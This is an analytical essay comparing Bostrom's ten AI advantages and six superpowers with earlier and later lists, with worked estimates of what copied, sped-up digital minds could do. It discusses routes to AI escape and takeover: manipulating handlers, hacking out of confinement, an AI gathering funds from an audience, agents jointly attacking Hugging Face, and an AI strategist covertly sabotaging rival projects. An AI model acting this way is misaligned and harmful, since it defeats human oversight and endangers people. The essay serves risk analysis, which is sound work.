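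In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom gave several reasons why superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. AIs would help to build better AIs, and funding would grow as each improvement became more valuable. Even if nobody improved the software, faster processors would make the same program think faster. After processor speed had doubled a few times, the program would be a "weak superintelligence", much like Vinge's weakly superhuman mind.

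He also thought developers might copy skills from one AI to another. Once one AI had mastered a field, later ones could load its program or its network's connection strengths and skip the training. He concluded that the achievements of artificial minds are "additive" in a way that human achievements mostly are not. Sotala's entry on the transfer of skills came 14 years later.

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000, printed in the journal *Futures* in 2003), Bostrom listed four consequences of human-level AI. People could copy it easily, it would lead quickly to AI above the human level, it would speed up progress in other technologies, and it might act as an independent agent and not merely as a tool. He estimated that if computing speed kept doubling every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times as fast as people within 14 years (seven doublings multiply speed by 128).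 He acknowledged that AI research might run into diminishing returns and saw no clear way to predict whether it would.

The sociologist Steve Fuller objected that he would take such machines more seriously if ordinary middle-class people around the world were going to have them. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom replied that cheap copying might soon produce a great many AIs. But he also argued that a few AIs could have large effects, because they might invent things that spread quickly, such as molecular machines that build copies of themselves. This second argument depends on how well AIs do one kind of work, which he later called technology research, rather than on how many AIs there are.

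His longest early list is in a paper on ethics. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, named eight unusual aspects of superintelligence:

- It may be the last invention people ever need to make.
- It will speed up technological progress in all other fields.
- It will lead to more advanced superintelligence, through better hardware and changes to its own source code.
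- Artificial minds are easy to copy.
- Superintelligence may emerge suddenly, perhaps within days of human-level AI.
- Artificial minds may be autonomous agents.
- They need not have humanlike motives.
- They may not have humanlike psyches.

Only some of these are advantages. A mind without humanlike motives might want only to serve humanity, or only to make paperclips. Bostrom thought artificial minds might easily avoid some human biases but also make mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make". He was also cautious about copying, since it might be more efficient to give all the hardware to one mind.

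At least three of the later superpowers already appear in this paper, though not as a list. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to outdo people at research and long-term planning, and he thought one confined to a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it. For the last point, he cited an experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person played the machine. He also suggested that a superintelligence might be better at research than all humans combined, which is close to the standard he set for a superpower in 2014.

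### The ten advantages in chapter 3

The five hardware advantages in the book compare brains with machines, mostly in numbers:

| Advantage | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of computational elements | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz (cycles a second) | A microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times as fast |
| Internal communication speed | Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less | Light travels at 300,000,000 metres a second |
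| Number of computational elements | Somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons | Hardware can fill a warehouse or more |
| Storage capacity | Four or five chunks of information in working memory; about a billion bits in long-term memory, on one estimate | Larger working memory; even a cheap smartphone stores about a hundred times as many bits |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors, etc. | Noisy neurons, fatigue after a few hours, decay after a few decades | Reliable transistors, no fatigue, room for millions of sensors, hardware that can change with the task |

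Bostrom used the communication speeds to calculate how large a mind could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A nerve fibre carries a signal at most 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. He gave the volume as 0.11 cubic metres, which is that of a sphere 60 centimetres across. For an electronic system he gave 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. That figure fits signals travelling at about 70% of the speed of light, nearer their speed in glass fibre than in empty space.

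A volume of 0.11 cubic metres is about 80 times that of a human brain, so at that delay, slow nerves do not explain why our brains are small. Bostrom named skull size and the energy a brain uses as the most obvious limits. He also noted that a human brain is only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so a bigger brain doesn't automatically make a cleverer animal. In 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared well with a computer's, though the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for it.

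The other five advantages concern software:

- *Editability.* Researchers could add neurons to one region of an uploaded brain, or make them fire more readily, and watch what happened. Doing this to a living brain would be far harder.
- *Duplicability.* A digital mind can have as many exact copies as the hardware will run, whereas a human baby remembers nothing that its parents learned.
- *Goal coordination.* A "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the inefficiencies of human groups whose members want different things.
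- *Memory sharing.* A billion copies could synchronise their databases, so that each knew everything that any of them had learned in the previous hour.
- *New modules, modalities and algorithms.* Seeing feels easy because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A digital mind might have similar machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy.

Memory sharing might resolve Hanson's worry about merging what different copies have learned, but Bostrom said the minds must store what they know in a standard format, which the first uploads would not do. Each copy would also need some way to pick out the little that was useful to it, because a billion copies together accumulate about 114,000 years of experience every hour.

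The ten entries do not include self-improvement, better motivation or freedom from human bias. Yudkowsky had made self-improvement one of his ten advantages in 2002, and Sotala had given it a whole category.

### Resemblance and debt

Three of Bostrom's software headings (editability, duplicability and goal coordination) are words Muehlhauser and Salamon had used two years earlier. Both lists also compare human and chimpanzee brains, and both put the number of steps a brain can take in quick succession at about a hundred. But Muehlhauser and Salamon gave the top speed of nerve signals as 75 metres a second, while Bostrom gave it as 120.

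In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked Hanson, Yudkowsky, Chalmers, Salamon and Shulman for discussions, and Muehlhauser and Shulman for especially detailed comments. He did not thank Sotala. He did not connect any of the people he thanked with the ten advantages, and he wrote that "the influences are too many to fully document". His list resembles the earlier ones, and he knew several of the people who wrote them, but that does not establish that he took his list from theirs. He had also been writing about copying and the transfer of skills since the 1990s, so some of the influence may have gone the other way.

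Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. He compared it with, among other works, the 2012 edited volume that included Muehlhauser and Salamon's survey.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom also describes three forms of superintelligence in Chapter 3, where he begins to connect properties with kinds of work. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

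Other things being equal, he wrote, a speed superintelligence should be best at work with many steps that must happen in order. A collective one should be best at work that can be divided into parts, or that calls for many perspectives and skills. The third form should be able to solve some problems that the other two cannot. He expected the parts of these problems to depend on one another, so that nobody can check one step without having solved the rest. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone in a cork-lined bedroom, and Bostrom doubted that an office building full of hacks could have produced its equal. He speculated that philosophy might be such a case, and that even our most celebrated philosophers were barely able to do it, like dogs walking on their hind legs.

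*Superintelligence 5*, another post for the online reading group on the book, questions whether collectives are best at anything. A mind that runs ten times as fast can do the work of ten people by taking their parts in turn, without losing time explaining things to colleagues. It can also do jobs they can't share. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Groups bring together people who think differently, but a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

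Bostrom also distinguished a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after inventing better minds or tools. He held that the three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the others.

### The six superpowers

Chapter 6 moves from broad kinds of work to six particular tasks. The uses in the table follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*:

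| Task | Skills it calls for | Use to an AI seeking power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI and finding ways to improve thinking | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology and persuading them | Winning support, steering people's decisions, talking its way out of confinement |
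| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, breaking out of confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Any intellectual work that people will pay for | Making money to spend on its plans |

Bostrom showed how the tasks might fit together by annotating Yudkowsky's story about a machine that orders custom proteins by email. In the version he gave, the AI also has to find a person willing to mix the vials, and the first molecular machine is crude but builds better ones. Only the first and last stages, designing the proteins and improving the machines, require a superpower, which is technology research in both cases. Finding a gullible stranger on the internet takes ordinary human skill. Bostrom pointed out that devising the plan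 does too, because a human thought of it.

The story assumes that the AI is online. If it isn't, it might use social manipulation to get the people around it to let it out, or hacking to let itself out. If it can do neither, it might first use intelligence amplification to become good at one of them. Bostrom thought that some subsets of the six superpowers would be enough to acquire the rest, such as intelligence amplification alone, or strategizing together with social manipulation.

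### Better than whom?

By Bostrom's definition, a system has a superpower if it "sufficiently excels" at one of the six tasks. For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, the system must be highly skilled compared with the other agents it deals with, such as strategic rivals, the people it tries to influence or computer security experts. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, it must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. The reading group's summary applies the second, stricter standard to all six.

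Neither standard compares the machine with one typical person. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom used a representative adult with modern tools as his "human baseline", but a machine that reaches that baseline is at the start of a takeoff and has no superpowers.

Suppose the rest of the world's capability in technology research is 100 on some scale. A machine that scores 40 might outdo any single company or university, but it doesn't have the superpower. A machine that scores 150 probably does, depending on what "substantially" means. If the owner then sells a copy to a rival government, the rest of the world for each machine includes the other machine and scores 250, so neither has the superpower.

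But if the two copies pursued one goal, it might make more sense to treat them as a single agent with a capability of 300. Copying can therefore create a superpower or destroy one, depending on whether the copies work together. Bostrom did not discuss this case, but this conclusion follows from his definition.

Bostrom concluded that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time. This follows for the three tasks with the stricter standard, since two agents can't each exceed a total that includes the other. It is less obvious for hacking, because two equally good machines could both be far better than every human security expert. His conclusion holds for hacking only if the experts each machine has to beat include the other machine.

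Intelligence amplification also differs from what Bostrom called the crossover, the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than others do. Suppose a laboratory has 500 engineers, and its AI begins to contribute more to its own development than they do. The AI has passed the crossover, but it does not have the superpower if 20,000 engineers elsewhere are improving AI faster than it can. Passing the crossover might help it catch up with them.

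### Where the older advantages went

The next table shows how the older items connect to the superpowers in the book. "Stated" means that Bostrom connected the item to the superpower himself. "Partly stated" means that he connected it to a broader kind of work, and "inferred" means that the connection comes from comparing the texts.

| Older item | Among the ten advantages | Among the six superpowers | Connection |
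|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed | A cause of success at several | Partly stated |
| Parallel capacity and memory | Number of computational elements; storage capacity | A cause of success at several | Inferred |
| Accuracy and exact records | Reliability, lifespan, sensors, etc. | A cause of success at several | Inferred |
| Copying | Duplicability | A cause of success at several | Partly stated |
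| Shared goals | Goal coordination | A cause of success at several | Inferred |
| Communication and sharing skills | Memory sharing | A cause of success at several | Inferred |
| New senses or modules | New modules, modalities and algorithms | Technology research and others | Partly stated |
| Self-improvement | No entry | Intelligence amplification | Stated |
| Hacking to get hardware | No entry | Hacking | Stated |
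| Earning money for hardware | No entry | Economic productivity | Partly stated |
| Better motivation | Only freedom from fatigue | No entry | – |
| Human biases | No entry | Social manipulation | Inferred |

Self-improvement changed the most. For Sotala, a mind had an advantage if it could improve its algorithms at all more easily than people can improve theirs. To have the superpower of intelligence amplification, it has to be better at the job than everyone else put together. Bostrom dealt with the pace of improvement separately, in chapter 4, where he wrote that:

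rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into the system, whereas Sotala had used the term for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the designers double their effort but the system becomes twice as hard to improve, it improves at the same rate as before. Bostrom called the expression qualitative because nobody had said how to measure any of its terms.

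Speed, copying and coordination stayed on the list of properties. In his remarks about speed and collective superintelligence, Bostrom explained which sorts of work these properties should help with, but he didn't say which ones matter for each of the six tasks. Some of the connections are easy to guess. A thousand copies could each search a different program for security flaws, and one flaw might be enough to break in. Copies deceiving a thousand different people would have to keep their stories consistent, so they would gain a lot from a shared memory. An invention in which each part depends on the last would benefit more from speed.

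Hacking and earning money were minor points in Sotala's survey. His calculation about stolen computers was meant to show how many copies a digital mind could run. Bostrom counts both as superpowers, and both have uses unrelated to copying. Hacking might let a single program escape confinement, and money can pay for laboratories or lawyers as well as servers. They are also partly interchangeable, since an AI that can't steal a data centre may be able to rent one.

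Motivation nearly disappeared as an advantage. In the ten entries, Bostrom mentioned that microprocessors don't get tired, but not that a mind might edit away boredom or weakness of will. He covered goals in a separate chapter, where he argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

Sotala had given human biases a whole category, because a machine without them would think better than we do. The closest parallel in Bostrom's chapter on superpowers is the gullible stranger who mixes the vials. Bostrom did not present this as a version of Sotala's point, but the two are related, because overconfidence and wishful thinking make people easier to manipulate. Sotala's advantage requires a machine to be free of human biases, but a machine that shared them could still exploit them if it knew about them, just as a greedy con artist can exploit other people's greed.

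## What does a task list show that an advantage list does not?

Bostrom's ten advantages and six superpowers are starting points for two different arguments. Someone who starts from an advantage might reason like this:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy.
2. Being easy to copy makes a mind much better at something that matters.
3. So digital minds can become much better than people at something that matters.

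Someone who starts from a task might reason like this:

1. A machine that far outdid the world's security experts at hacking could seize computers, money and infrastructure.
2. Some machine will become that good at hacking.
3. So some machine will be able to seize computers, money and infrastructure.

In both arguments, the first step is easy to accept, but the second is much harder to establish. A mind can be easy to copy even if the copies are useless, and we can know what a brilliant hacker could do without knowing why a machine would become one.

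*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes the premise that an early superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to take control of every resource on Earth. The six superpowers cover only the cognitive means, so a machine could, for example, excel at designing weapons but have no facilities to build them.

### When a property doesn't help

A property can help with one task and hurt another, which complicates Danaher's request, in his IEET post, for advantages of the right kind. A shared memory lets copies keep a false story consistent, but an investigator who captures one copy may learn what all of them know. AISafety.info's introductory article *Human level is not the limit* suggests that the processes that make future systems more intelligent could also make them more determined and courageous. A commenter objected that courage can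 get in the way of running a reliably profitable business, because it sometimes means charging into a loss.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer may be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. One member of the reading group answered that if there are elephants, humans may soon follow.

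Another member asked why general intelligence should get the credit for human success. People might have pulled ahead of other animals because they became better at storing and communicating what they knew. If so, bigger brains mattered mainly because they improved performance at this one task, and they made little difference to the balance of power before that. Davis's elephants would be an example of animals that have big brains but aren't good at the task.

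### A thousand copies at ten times human speed

Suppose a system has the ability of an ordinary adult, thinks ten times as fast, and runs as 1,000 copies that share a goal and never need rest. In a week the copies do 1,000 × 10 × 168 = 1.68 million hours of thinking, as much as 42,000 full-time workers. A course that takes a person eight years of full-time study would take one copy about ten weeks, if it could learn everything from a screen. Copies of the graduate could then replace the other 999.

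*Economic productivity* is the easiest of the six tasks to quantify. If each of the 42,000 workers would earn $100,000, the copies earn $4.2 billion a year before hardware costs. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion, so the copies fall short of Bostrom's standard by a factor of over 20,000. Matching the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers hour for hour would take about 83 million copies. That hardware could run 830 million copies at normal speed, nearly three times as many as in Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes.

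The copies would still need customers, bank accounts and somebody willing to sign contracts with them. Nobody knows how much of the world's paid work a digital mind could do through a screen, or how far wages would fall once it started doing that work. Very large profits would also provoke a reaction. When a member of the reading group imagined an AI trader with trillions of dollars, another replied that the world would shut the stock markets before it allowed that. A third thought that an AI could make billions by trading, but would have to buy and run companies to make much more than that.

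In *technology research*, 42,000 workers would be a small addition to the world's millions of researchers, and they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of technological development into a much shorter period. A thousand ordinary copies would be far too few to do that, but they might dominate a small field. If only 200 people work on some branch of mathematics, the copies could put in 210 times as many hours, without needing a laboratory. But it is uncertain whether any number of ordinary mathematicians could do what the best few do.

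*Intelligence amplification* raises the same doubt about ordinary researchers, and here the copies would need chips to run their experiments as well as themselves. To have the superpower, they would have to outdo all the other laboratories, which have their own AI workers, including Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents.

The copies have better prospects at *hacking*, because they can divide up the search for flaws and don't need anyone to trust them. They need network access and good training in computer security, which would plausibly be enough to break into many ordinary targets. The attack on Hugging Face shows that hundreds of copies can work together on an attack, though the model behind those agents was not equivalent to an ordinary adult. The copies might fail against well-defended systems, whose owners could have their own copies looking for the same flaws.

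*Social manipulation* can go only as fast as the other person responds. If someone takes a minute to answer a message, a copy has ten minutes to prepare for the reply, or it can keep ten conversations going, so that the group holds 10,000 at once. This could be enough for a large campaign of fraud or propaganda. But speed and numbers don't make any copy more persuasive than a well-prepared person, and they do little to shorten the months that a cautious official may need to trust a stranger.

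A case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows why access matters. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a language model with an X account asked its audience for money to rent a server, and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations. The model needed an audience to do this, but not a thousand cooperating copies of itself.

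*Strategizing* is the hardest to judge. While a government thinks for a week, each copy gets ten weeks of thinking, and some of the copies can play the government in rehearsals. But they can't rehearse against plans they don't know about, and they may all overlook the same move. One member of the reading group wasn't sure what superpower-level strategy would look like unless it amounted to great skill at more specific tasks.

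Most of the difficulty of a takeover comes from having opponents. Bostrom asked what abilities an agent would need to take over much of the accessible universe if it was patient, careful about existential risks, free of internal conflict and unopposed. He concluded that existing human abilities would be enough. A thousand copies of an ordinary adult would therefore easily have the abilities needed, as long as nobody opposed them.

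### Six superpowers or one?

Bostrom thought intelligence amplification alone might be enough to acquire the other five superpowers, so he didn't present the six as independent. If it is also the only realistic way to acquire them, anyone who doubts that a machine will achieve intelligence amplification has reason to doubt all six. In that case, the list contains one reason to expect a very powerful machine and five things the machine might do with its power.

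The step from amplification to the other superpowers could also be slow. A member of the reading group pointed out that an AI that changes its own architecture might have to learn everything again, so it would make sense to learn only what it needed for the next redesign and leave other skills until the design had settled. Books wouldn't be enough to learn those skills, because military and commercial secrets would stay out of reach until people trusted the AI, and projects that depend on trial and error would take time. A rival project might overtake it in the meantime.

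Another member agreed that amplification seemed the most important superpower but thought that other superpowers could start the process. An extremely persuasive machine could get human researchers to improve it. A machine with a great deal of money and ordinary social skills could hire them, and it could get the money by working or hacking. A machine good at technology research could sell its inventions.

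This reply gives the machine several starting points, but most of them still depend on it improving itself. The largest AI companies already have plenty of money and willing researchers. A machine that acquired both would be in roughly the same position, and it would get much further only if extra effort in AI research produced large gains. Money and persuasion could therefore replace the machine's own talent for research, but they couldn't make AI easier to improve. They are more clearly separate reasons for concern when the machine uses them for other purposes, such as bribing officials.

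*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, questions whether any single kind of improvement could produce all six superpowers. It distinguishes several meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book. If intelligence is the ability to do nearly everything a human mind can, a machine that exceeds us will probably have all six. But that ability is a large collection of skills, and there may be no single quantity for the machine to keep increasing. If intelligence is a single quantity, like an IQ score, explosive growth is easier to imagine, but a very high score might not make the machine good at dealing with people. Skill at prediction and planning wouldn't be enough either, since a machine that plans well may still be unable to hold a conversation.

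A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. That seems right, but the abilities may not improve at the same pace. A programmer can find out in seconds whether new code runs, while someone practising persuasion has to wait for other people to respond.

A machine that is intelligent in even the broadest sense may not have a superpower in the stricter sense. To outdo eight billion people at once, it would also need to be very fast, run as many copies, or invent something that multiplied its efforts. Speed and copying can provide the extra output, which is one good reason to keep both kinds of list.

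### What can be tested

Researchers can test whether a machine can do a task by setting the task and scoring the result. The reading group's suggestions for further work included better ways of measuring particular cognitive abilities. Properties are often even easier to check, but researchers may learn very little from them about what a machine can do at the time. For example, people could easily copy and edit the chess programs of the 1970s, but this did not make anyone powerful.

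Those properties can matter a great deal once a machine becomes good at something. Suppose a system succeeds in one hacking attempt in a thousand. A tester who gives it ten attempts has only about a 1% chance of seeing a success, and will probably conclude that it can't do the task. If a thousand copies make ten attempts each, they can expect about ten successes. A tester who knows how little the system costs to run will know to try more than ten times.

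Some tasks are also hard to test in realistic conditions. Volunteers can rate an AI's arguments in a laboratory, but a full test of social manipulation would involve trying to win over a real government. Bostrom's standards make testing harder still, because they compare the AI with the rest of civilisation, and nobody can give civilisation the same test. Opponents also respond to attacks, so a machine that breaks into a hundred test systems has shown only what it can do before anyone repairs them.

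### Later lists

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a later paper by Sotala (2016), combined the two approaches. It described four ways an AI might gain a decisive advantage. Three were sudden: a hardware overhang, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion, each of which could contribute to the others. In the fourth, people gradually handed over more work to machines because the machines were cheaper or better at it. By "disjunctive" Sotala meant that any one path could be enough, so blocking one would not make people safe.

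In a 2018 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala kept these routes and added what he called crucial capabilities, which could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) explained that a machine might be poor at most things and still have the few abilities it needed to take over the world. He focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and said there were no doubt others.

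The first two resemble Bostrom's superpowers, but Sotala used the lower threshold of a "major strategic advantage", enough to pose a risk of catastrophe, which he defined as serious worldwide damage with at least ten million deaths. How much ability this takes depends on circumstances, such as how well the world can defend against biological attack. He pointed out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. A thousand ordinary copies that earned a tiny fraction of the world's income might still reach Sotala's threshold if they had the right access.

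In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist, which makes the company more powerful and nudges it towards increasingly questionable actions. The AI also writes code that quietly sabotages other AI projects. It officially remains confined, but it can use Google's money, staff and reputation. The AI needs neither copies of itself nor great speed. The scenario is mostly about strategizing, one of Bostrom's six tasks, and the company provides what the AI lacks.

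Sotala also gave a reason why an AI might act long before it had a superpower. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today. If it waits a year, its chance will rise to 60%, but there is a 95% chance that a rival AI will act first and leave it with no chance at all. Waiting therefore gives it only a 3% chance, so it does better to act now, even though it will almost certainly fail. The attempt could do enormous harm to people.

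Yudkowsky and Soares began with the properties a digital mind could have. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of their book's online supplement, says that physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences. They estimated that even if a machine needed a thousand transistor switches in a row to reproduce one firing of a neuron, it could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They noted that this estimate covers the signal a neuron sends but not the computation that determines whether it fires, though they would be surprised if that took many more steps.

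They suggested that being strongly superior in only one or two ways might be decisive, as small advantages in science, technology and planning had been for the Spanish conquistadors. But the Spanish also had thousands of local allies and the help of smallpox, which makes the example less clear. The supplement refers readers to the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", for a fuller argument that intelligence brings power.

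Other writers spend less time on this step. AISafety.info lists size, speed, copying, self-modification and tireless dedication, and concludes that a system with all of them would hugely outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion. It compares such a system to a hive of thousands or millions of "supergeniuses", which assumes that each member is brilliant. Size and copying alone don't establish that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies a wider gap of this kind, the lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current capabilities to threatening humanity.

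Yudkowsky and Soares wrote such an account as a fictional story in the second part of their book. The AI in it is about as clever as a "moderately genius human", according to AI Frontiers, and it beats humanity because it can copy itself, think fast and work around the clock. They also described tasks, such as paying or blackmailing people and hacking into infrastructure, but didn't claim to know which of these an AI would use. They argued that we can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat any human, even though we can't predict its moves.

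But people are sure about Stockfish because it has been tested on the task itself, in a vast number of games under fixed rules and against strong opponents. Nobody had to infer its strength from its speed. There is no such record for taking over the world, and a review of the book in Lawfare treated whether a misaligned AI would succeed as an open question.
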